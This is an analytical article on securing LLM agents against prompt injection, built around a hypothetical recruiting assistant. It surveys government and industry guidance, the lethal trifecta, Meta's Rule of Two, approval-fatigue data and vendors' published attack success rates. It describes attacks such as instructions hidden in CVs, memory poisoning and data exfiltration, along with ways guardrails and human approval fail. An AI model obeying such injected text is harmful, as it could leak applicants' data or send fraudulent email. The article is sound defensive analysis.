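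For now, an agent that must do anything a document asks can't have a strong guarantee of this kind unless a person checks its important actions. Many jobs are narrower. For CV screening, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* suggests the map-reduce or dual-model pattern. The recruiter's assistant could pass each CV to a separate model that has no tools and returns only a score.

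## The UK cyber agency's advice on where not to use an agent

A company that enforces limits outside the model still has to decide which jobs to give an agent. In the December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that compares prompt injection with SQL injection, David C concludes that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after all its protections, it may not be a good use for a language model.

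### The procedure

The post arranges its advice to match a European standard for AI security. For someone planning an agent, it amounts to five steps:

1. **Assume the model can be confused.** Developers, security staff and whoever is responsible for the risk should know that no product will remove it.
2. **Judge the impact as if the attacker held the tools.** The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to everything the model can call.
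3. **Constrain actions with ordinary software.** These limits should hold whatever the model reads, so they can't depend on another language model.
4. **Log and monitor.** The records may need to include everything the model reads and writes, as well as its tool calls.
5. **Reject the use if the remaining risk is intolerable.**

The second step makes the problem easier to assess, because the company can list the tools the recruiter's assistant has and work out what a hostile candidate could do with them. If the assistant can search every application and email anyone, a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV could steal the other applicants' details. Nobody can say how often the assistant will obey such an instruction, because that depends on attackers who haven't tried yet.

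Monitoring works best alongside the limits in step three. David C expects attackers to need several tries, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. But an attacker who buys their own copy of the product and practises on it will leave no failures in the company's logs.

David C also recommends making attacks harder, for example by marking outside text as data. He is wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can endlessly reword an attack. He also warns buyers about any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

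The post doesn't define an intolerable risk. Taken literally, the second step would rule out almost any agent with a company email account, because a criminal with direct access to that account could do a lot of damage. It makes more sense to reassess the impact once the software limits are in place, and to reject the use only if the worst case is still intolerable.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

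For step three, David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company wouldn't let an outsider use its internal tools, so a model reading that outsider's email shouldn't have access to them either.

Under this rule, the recruiter's assistant could look up a salary budget while working on the hiring manager's request, but would lose access to the budget once it opened a candidate's email, even if it still held a valid password for the budget system. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly distinguishes a credential that opens a system from the authority to take a particular action there.

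To apply the rule, software must identify who wrote each piece of text. That is difficult when the hiring manager forwards a candidate's email, or when a criminal has taken over the manager's account. If the prompt contains text from several people, the safe choice is to allow only the actions that every one of them is permitted to take, which is close to how FIDES combines its labels.

Some tasks also require the assistant to have more authority than whoever wrote the text it reads. Candidates aren't allowed to score their own applications, so a strict version of the rule would stop the assistant from recording a score after reading a CV. The company would have to make an exception for scoring, and the hidden line in the CV could then influence the score.

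### Government and industry guidance

In May 2026, cyber agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It is stricter than David C's post about which jobs are suitable for agents. The agencies, including the NCSC, say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

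The guidance covers more than prompt injection. One of its scenarios describes a purchasing agent with access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. The company checks the agent's permissions only once, at installation. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action, so logging alone would have given the company little protection. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss.

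The agencies say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. They recommend requiring approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of a network. OpenAI's confirmation rules only partly meet this standard, because its staff write the rules but the model applies them.

Although the guidance is limited to low-risk tasks, it also includes controls for high-stakes actions. One reason the agencies give is that an agent approved for a low-risk task might move on to riskier ones by itself. They recommend starting with little autonomy and expanding it gradually, and putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and tests mature. They consider today's tests too sensitive to small changes in wording and too unlike real use to validate an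 agent reliably. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to follow the guidance and suggested live monitoring and a way to halt an agent.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. The Forum agrees with the agencies that security shouldn't rest on detection alone, and that limits outside the model's reasoning are valuable because an attacker can't remove them by persuading the model. But it also argues that such limits may not balance security and usefulness well enough by themselves, and suggests adding classifiers.

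The main disagreement is about who decides what is too risky. The Frontier Model Forum leaves deployers to weigh usefulness against security, and doesn't advise against any category of use. It notes that some users are more skilled and more tolerant of risk than others. That flexibility suits a company with a good security team. Other companies are safer with the agencies' rule, although it also excludes some sensitive tasks that a well-contained agent could do. The Forum's members sell agents, so they have a commercial reason to prefer the looser advice.

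### The lethal trifecta

The Forum identifies dangerous combinations of powers using Willison's lethal trifecta of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. It suggests that it may be worth ruling out agents with all three for higher-risk uses. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) goes further and advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

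Users can create the combination without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers, and one tool may read private files while another fetches web pages. Some tools provide more than one of the three powers. An email tool, for instance, holds private messages and receives whatever strangers send. Willison points out that suppliers usually fix such flaws in their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, but can't do that for combinations their customers put together.

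The route for sending data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove, as Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, because an agent without it is still useful for much else. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode takes this approach. But the route is easy to leave partly open. In January 2026, researchers at Prompt Armor showed that Claude Cowork's list of approved sites included one of Anthropic's own services, through which an attacker could collect a user's files.

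The trifecta covers only data theft, and Willison welcomed a rule from Meta that also takes in other harmful actions.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
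- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta based the rule partly on one for programmers of the Chromium browser, which allows at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Chromium Docs*).

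An agent can change its pair of properties during a session if the change prevents an attack. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the web with no access to internal systems. When it then gains that access, software permanently turns off its ability to communicate.

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, called the rule the best practical advice available. He objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

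Ayzenberg's reply covers an agent that could delete important files, since such an agent also has B. But the reply makes the rule harder to apply, because someone has to decide which systems matter, and most useful agents can affect at least one that does.

Another weakness is that the limit applies only within a single session. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can store a malicious input in its memory and act on it much later. An agent might therefore read a stranger's email in one session and use its private data and tools in the next, without having all three properties at once. MemGhost planted instructions in agents' saved notes, which shows that this is a practical concern. To close the gap, an operator would have to treat notes from any session with untrusted content as untrusted too.

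Meta itself says that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of injection, such as false statements in an answer, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

### One assistant with three powers

Suppose the recruiter's company wants the assistant to read outside email, search company files and send replies. The assistant would then have all three parts of the trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. By the NCSC's test, the company should imagine letting a stranger search its files and send email in its name.

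The table shows what changes as the company removes each power or requires approval for it.

| Change | What a successful attacker could still do | What the recruiter loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | Steal any file the assistant can find, and send fraudulent email from a genuine company address | Nothing |
| No outside email | Attack through a forwarded message, a colleague's hijacked account or a CV saved in the files | Help with candidates' messages |
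| No file search | Send false replies, and leak other messages the assistant can read | Answers that need company information |
| No sending | Mislead the recruiter with a false summary or draft | The time it takes to check and send replies |
| Approval for each file | Leak the files the recruiter approved | Uninterrupted searches |
| Approval for each reply | Send anything the recruiter approves by mistake | The time it takes to check every reply |

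Some of these changes do less than they seem to. Blocking outside email still leaves untrusted content if the company's files include CVs. Blocking file search still leaves private data within reach if the assistant can read the whole mailbox. Removing the email tool still leaves other ways for data to get out. In EchoLeak, displaying an answer was enough to send data to an attacker.

Restricting who receives the replies is also difficult. Letting the assistant reply only to the person who wrote would not prevent theft, because that person may be the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum suggests allowing email only to approved recipients, which would stop that theft but also stop the assistant from answering new candidates. Even emailing only the user may be unsafe. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. An agent could email its own user without approval, and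 opening the message could send data to an attacker.

A better design would handle routine questions separately. For these, the assistant would see only one candidate's messages and a folder of facts that any candidate may know, such as the hiring timetable. It could reply to that candidate without approval. A candidate who deceived it would get only facts they were allowed to know or a false reply to their own email, so they would have little reason to try. This also follows the rule that the assistant's privileges should drop to those of the message's author.

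If a question required a confidential file, software would turn off the assistant's ability to send messages before it opened the file, as in Meta's one-way switch. The assistant would write a draft, and the app would display it without loading anything from outside. The recruiter would check the draft and send it. The company would keep most of the time savings on routine email, and the recruiter would have far fewer messages to approve.

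### Approval when requests are frequent

The number of messages the recruiter has to approve matters because people check frequent requests badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of poor checking. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command.

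143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated alternative to these requests, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that auto mode missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

Testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and fatigue cut that to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have missed most of the early ones because they didn't understand the commands or cared less about code that wasn't theirs. A recruiter might be better at noticing another applicant's details in a message. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the alternative.

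Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to a long series of small ones, though they may just disagree with plans more often. The Frontier Model Forum says that requests users click through may create an "illusion of oversight".

Too many permission requests can also lead people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. So for the company, requiring approval for every reply is a much weaker protection than removing the agent's ability to send replies. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is consistent with its findings if such reviews are rare.

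In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would rather find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

A company could accept every measurement so far and still have two reasonable answers about the assistant. Suppose that the version with all three powers would save £60,000 of staff time a year, and the divided version £40,000. The company expects 200 attacks a year and thinks each has a 0.1% chance of success. Of the successful attacks, 99% would cost £20,000 and 1% would expose every applicant's file and cost £5 million. The average successful attack would then cost £69,800, and the expected loss would be:

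> 200 × 0.001 × £69,800 ≈ £14,000 a year

If the divided version prevents these losses, it averages £40,000, while the version with all three powers averages £46,000 but has a 1 in 500 chance each year of losing £5 million. A large company might accept that risk, but a small one that would be bankrupted by the loss should choose the divided version despite its lower average.

The expected-loss calculation also depends heavily on the attack success rate. If the rate were above about 0.14% instead of 0.1%, the divided version would be better on average too. No current test can measure a future attacker's success that precisely. Even on the same coding scenarios, the stronger version of Shade did far better against Opus 5 than the original. The worst case is easier to estimate because it depends mainly on what the assistant can reach.

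*The Economist* argued in September 2025 that AI developers should think like Victorian engineers, who couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron, so they built in extra strength. Willison mostly agrees that software built on language models needs tolerances and redundancy, but doesn't think the approach is appropriate for security. Unlike faulty iron, an attacker searches for weaknesses, and Willison argues that if 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will find one of them.

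Willison's objection is strong when attackers can keep trying, but weaker when an applicant sends one CV. Even against a persistent attacker, an extra layer of defence can help if it limits what the agent can reach, because rewording the injected prompt doesn't bypass that limit.

### Whether to block AI browsers

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers, which can read pages and act on them for the user. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes its advice that security chiefs "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future". Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that the firm thought the default settings put convenience ahead of security, and that organisations with little tolerance for risk might need to keep the block for longer.

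Prompt injection was only one of Gartner's reasons. It also worried that agents would book the wrong flights, that browsers would send confidential data to AI companies' servers, and that employees would have an agent complete their security training for them. Better resistance to attacks would not solve these problems.

Javvad Malik of the security-training company KnowBe4 responded that blanket bans are rarely sustainable, and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser. Many Claude Code users bypass a control that interrupts their work, which lends some support to his view of bans. Employees might respond to a ban by using AI browsers on their own devices, where the company can't monitor them.

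The case for wider use has become stronger since Gartner's advice. Besides running its own browser tests, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents in 72 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. The success rate was 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's comparable review mode. The benefits may also be large. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the teams that chose it may already have been more productive.

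The zero reflects the models more than auto mode, since even without auto mode only 0.09% of attempts on Anthropic's latest models succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and had not adapted them to the newer ones. The test used a basic browser connection without the protections in both companies' own browser extensions, so it doesn't measure the finished products that Gartner wanted to block.

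An Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, wrote that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe that claim but wants more independent confirmation. The Black Hat demonstrations against five AI browsers and assistants, in the same month as the announcement, are a good reason to wait for that confirmation before letting a browser agent use accounts that hold confidential data.

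The same evidence doesn't justify blocking every use. An agent that compares public prices in a browser without access to the user's accounts gives an attacker little to steal and few ways to cause harm, so even the Five Eyes agencies' restriction to low-risk tasks permits it. A company could allow that use now and still block agents in browsers signed in to its email or finance systems.

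## What developers tell customers about the remaining risk

Few companies can run a large test before they give an agent access to their email, so they depend on what the agent's seller tells them. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, was unusually direct about the remaining risk. Anthropic had reduced the attack success rate in its browser extension to about 1%, but wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune. It opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan at the same time.

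The 1% success rate came from an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each test environment. Anthropic reported the rate as a share of attacks and did not say in how many environments at least one attack succeeded, so customers could not tell whether the successful attacks were spread across all the environments or concentrated in a few. Anthropic's 2026 system cards give both figures for most tests.

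### What four developers published

In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what the largest developers disclosed. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 showed how much the surface matters. In a coding test, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. On a graphical desktop, with thinking on and safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. (Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use tests.)

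OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores but did not break them down by surface or include results for repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 called it "our most secure model yet" and reported improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates.

OpenAI has since published more, and Meta has published detailed results. The table compares what each developer has disclosed about one of its models.

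| Developer and model | Surfaces | Attempts | Safeguards | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Browser, coding, computer use and tool use, each with its own rate | 10, 15 or 200 per scenario | Off and on, except in Gray Swan's benchmark | Anthropic and Gray Swan |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Coding, computer use and tool use, combined into one rate | 1 in OpenAI's tests, up to 15 in Gray Swan's | On in Gray Swan's test, not stated for OpenAI's | OpenAI and Gray Swan |
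| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 (July 2026) | Coding and simulated office tools | 1 and 5 in Meta's tests, up to 100 in Gray Swan's | Off | Meta and Gray Swan |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No separate rates | Not published | Not published | Google and four outside organisations |

Gemini 3 is older than the other three models, so the last row does not describe Google's practice with Gemini 4.

A relative improvement is hard for a customer to use without the starting rate. Halving an attack success rate of 80% still lets 40% of attacks succeed, while halving a rate of 2% leaves only 1%. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that training had "significantly boosted" Gemini's ability to ignore injected instructions. Google has also described how it looks for new attacks on Workspace, its office software, and adds defences against them. Kurakin and colleagues at Google did publish attack success rates for Gemini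 4 Argon, but in a research paper on attack methods, which few Workspace customers are likely to read.

Gray Swan tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but not always under the same conditions. Fable 5.1 and Astra are the easiest to compare because they faced almost the same set of attacks. Within fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 8.5% of the time against Astra. Fable 5.1 ran without injection-specific safeguards, while Astra ran with safeguards on, so extra protection can't explain Fable 5.1's lower rate. Meta's figures come from a different Gray Swan benchmark.

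Anthropic no longer reports results on this benchmark for some older models that Gray Swan's recent competitions targeted. Participants had tailored their attacks to those models, which made the models look weaker than ones nobody had targeted. Leaving them out makes the ranking fairer, but customers who still use one of them get no current figure.

In one test, Astra never attacked a part of the test system that it was supposed to leave alone, but OpenAI warned that this did not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use. The same caution applies equally to prompt injection, but OpenAI gave no similar warning there and described Astra's 99.99% resistance to direct attacks as "saturated".

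### Meta's two coding tests

Meta's disclosures show how much a result can depend on which test a developer chooses to publish. Meta acknowledged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that the first Muse Spark was susceptible to prompt injection when it worked as an agent. For the next version, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives results from two coding tests. In both, the attacker could write to files that the agent was likely to read, and tried to steal an access key planted for the test. If an attempt failed, the attacker could revise the text and try again.

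One test used 21 short, handcrafted tasks, and the other used 50 longer tasks from real software projects. Meta ran every model in the same open-source agent software, without defences against this kind of attack. The table shows the share of cases in which an attack succeeded.

| Model | Short tasks, 1 attempt | Short tasks, 5 attempts | Realistic tasks, 1 attempt | Realistic tasks, 5 attempts |
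|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 51.5% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.9% | 20.6% | 91.9% | 99.5% |

Meta could truthfully have advertised that no attack on Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in a coding test. A customer who relied on that result would have been badly misled about longer tasks, where some attacks succeeded. The tests also differed in the agent's tools, the files that carried the attack and the ways data could leave, so the results don't show that task length caused the difference.

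Meta concluded that the model's own resistance was not enough. It advised customers to restrict the agent's tools, isolate its workspace and filter outgoing traffic, and promised to publish example configurations. This advice is useful, but Meta gave no success rates with those controls in place, so customers can't tell how much they would help. The results also don't describe the other developers' finished coding products, which may have additional protections.

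### Filters sold as protection

Some customers buy extra protection from a security company. According to Sander Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, most of these companies sell automated attackers, which look for weaknesses in a customer's model, and guardrails, which are filters that classify its inputs and outputs. Schulhoff runs the red-teaming competition HackAPrompt and worked on the re-test of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues.

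Schulhoff describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is partly speculative. The vendor runs its automated attacker against the customer's model, produces alarming results, and then offers a guardrail that it says catches almost every attack. Schulhoff argues that the customer learns very little from the demonstration, because automated attackers succeed against every current model. He also says vendors usually test guardrails on a fixed set of prompts written to attack other systems. The re-test supports his view that such results are misleading.

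Another of his arguments is weaker because it relies on the number of possible prompts, not on how hard it is to find one that works. He calculates that this number has a million zeroes, so a guardrail that catches 99% of attacks would still miss more than anyone could ever try. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish. A reader replied that there are also countless ways to deceive a person, yet people become suspicious after a few failed attempts. A guardrail could help in the same way if it alerted someone who then blocked the sender.

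Schulhoff also found that guardrails did not discourage participants in his live competitions. But those participants had come to break the defences, whereas a criminal with thousands of possible targets might move on to an easier one.

Vendors have a reasonable reply to his claim that guardrails "don't work". Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks, and Anthropic's probes do much the same job as a commercial guardrail. In Anthropic's September coding tests, the probes stopped about 80% of the attacks by the stronger version of Shade that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5. But on Claude Sonnet 5, they reduced Shade's success rate only from 19.47% to 15.76% of attempts, so a vendor who advertised that a filter like this stops 80% of attacks would be badly wrong about that model.

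The evidence therefore supports saying that a filter reduces successful attacks on a named system, but not promising without qualification that it will stop them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns buyers about such promises.

Schulhoff is too reassuring when he says that assistants that only retrieve documents need no special protection from attacks as long as the company sets the right permissions. EchoLeak showed that an assistant could expose files to an outsider even when its user was entitled to read them. Schulhoff also has a commercial interest in the debate, since he sells courses and red-teaming services and recommends that companies hire or train someone with this expertise. Still, his preference for ordinary security measures, such as isolating code and limiting access to data, is consistent with the evidence on containment.

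### The law on security claims

In the US, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, considers both an advertisement's literal words and what a reasonable customer would take them to mean. "Blocks 99% of prompt injections" is an objective claim. "Protected against prompt injection" is vaguer, but many buyers would take it to mean that attacks don't work.

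Two FTC cases are useful analogies, although neither concerned prompt injection. Evolv sold AI-based weapons scanners to schools and other venues. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. In a settlement, Evolv agreed not to make unsupported claims about what its scanners could detect and to let some schools cancel their contracts.

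Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that Workado had developed the detector using academic writing, and that it was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general text. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

A guardrail vendor that measured 99% detection on old attacks and advertised that figure for attacks in general would be in a similar position to Workado. A vendor that found no successful attacks in its tests and then promised to stop them all would be more like Evolv. The FTC settled both cases, so no court decided whether the claims were deceptive, and the agency might treat claims about prompt injection differently.

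The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, requiring providers to disclose information even if they make no advertising claims. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that customers can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect it. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but it covers inputs designed to make a model err.

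The recruiter's assistant would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The company that sells the assistant would have to meet these duties, even if it bought the underlying model from someone else. It would therefore need test results for the assistant itself, with its own tools and permissions.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Neither article sets a maximum attack success rate or specifies what kind of attacker to test against, so a provider could comply with Article 13 using a fairly easy test unless technical standards or regulators require a harder one.

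### One sentence rewritten

Suppose the seller of the recruiter's assistant writes that "our agent is protected against prompt injection". The recruiter can't tell from this whether attacks never work, whether the seller's tests found none, or whether the seller has merely installed a filter. With invented results, a better statement might be:

> In November 2026, an outside firm tested version 3.2 of the assistant while it read CVs and email, searched company files and drafted replies. The testers knew how our safeguards worked, hid instructions in CVs and emails, and revised them after each failure. An attack succeeded if the assistant changed a candidate's score or put confidential information in a draft. The testers made 100 attempts at each of 60 scenarios. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded in 3 scenarios (12 of 6,000 attempts). With safeguards off, they succeeded in 15 scenarios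 (240 attempts). The safeguards also blocked 18 of 900 harmless requests. We did not test text that staff paste into the chat. An attack could still make a score or summary wrong, or put any file the assistant can open into a draft. Software outside the model stops the assistant from sending a draft until a user approves it, but approving a bad draft will send it. We recommend keeping the safeguards on, giving the assistant access only to files about the job being filled, checking each draft before approving it, and not rejecting a candidate on the score alone. These results no longer apply if you connect another tool or if we change the model.

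Only 0.2% of attempts worked with safeguards on, but attackers eventually broke 5% of scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks on the assistant, the true share could plausibly be between about 1% and 14%. The seller could include that range for buyers who want it.

The sentence about approval needs no attack success rate, because it describes a guarantee by construction.

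The test date matters because developers replace models quickly. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after publishing its results for Fable 5.1.

Developers should give customers only duties they can carry out. Anthropic advised users of Claude Cowork to watch for suspicious actions, which Simon Willison, quoted in VentureBeat, thought was unfair to people who aren't programmers. A recruiter can limit the assistant to one folder, but probably can't recognise an injection. Even checking drafts is a weak safeguard if there are too many, as Anthropic's experiment with approval requests showed.

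### Objections to fuller disclosure

Publishing attack success rates could help attackers choose targets. In Meta's results, attacks on Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded within five attempts 68.2% of the time in realistic coding work, but only 2.5% of the time with simulated office tools. The benefit to attackers is probably small, because they can buy the same product and practise on it. The difference is important to customers because it shows them where to add limits.

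Publishing the text of a working attack, or the exact rule a filter uses, would help most customers very little and attackers much more. A seller can leave these out and still publish its results. Meta similarly reports how often its model refuses dangerous chemical and biological requests without describing every safeguard against such misuse. Sellers also have good reason to delay news of a flaw that attackers could exploit immediately. EchoLeak, for example, became public after Microsoft had fixed it.

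A more serious concern is that customers will misread small percentages. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack on Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded only 0.3% of the time, but attacks succeeded within 100 attempts 23.8% of the time. How a developer presents a percentage can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. OpenAI reported that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose by less than four percentage points, although the failure rate fell by about 94%.

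Journalists can add to the confusion, as The Decoder did with its headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Sellers can reduce it by publishing how many scenarios they tested and the results after different numbers of attempts. Withholding these figures would not prevent misunderstanding, because customers would still have to interpret words like "protected".

Being open about risk can also put a company at a commercial disadvantage. VentureBeat opened its comparison with the 78.6% success rate against Opus 4.6, and had no equivalent figures for OpenAI or Google. A buyer in a hurry might prefer a competitor that had published no such figure. But VentureBeat credited Anthropic for its openness, and advised buyers to count missing data as a risk when they compare sellers. If enough buyers did so, withholding data would put a company at a disadvantage too.

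When a developer doesn't publish test results for its model, another company sometimes does. Meta published detailed results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including the 99.5% attack success rate within five attempts. But Meta competes with Google and chose the tests, so an independent comparison that included each company's finished product would serve customers better.

Even companies that publish their results have a reason to choose easy tests. If Anthropic switches to the stronger version of Shade, as it plans to, a competitor that keeps using an older attacker could report a much lower attack success rate for a less secure product. Large buyers can counter this by requiring every bidder's product to be tested against the same attackers, with the same number of attempts, on the tasks the buyer wants done.
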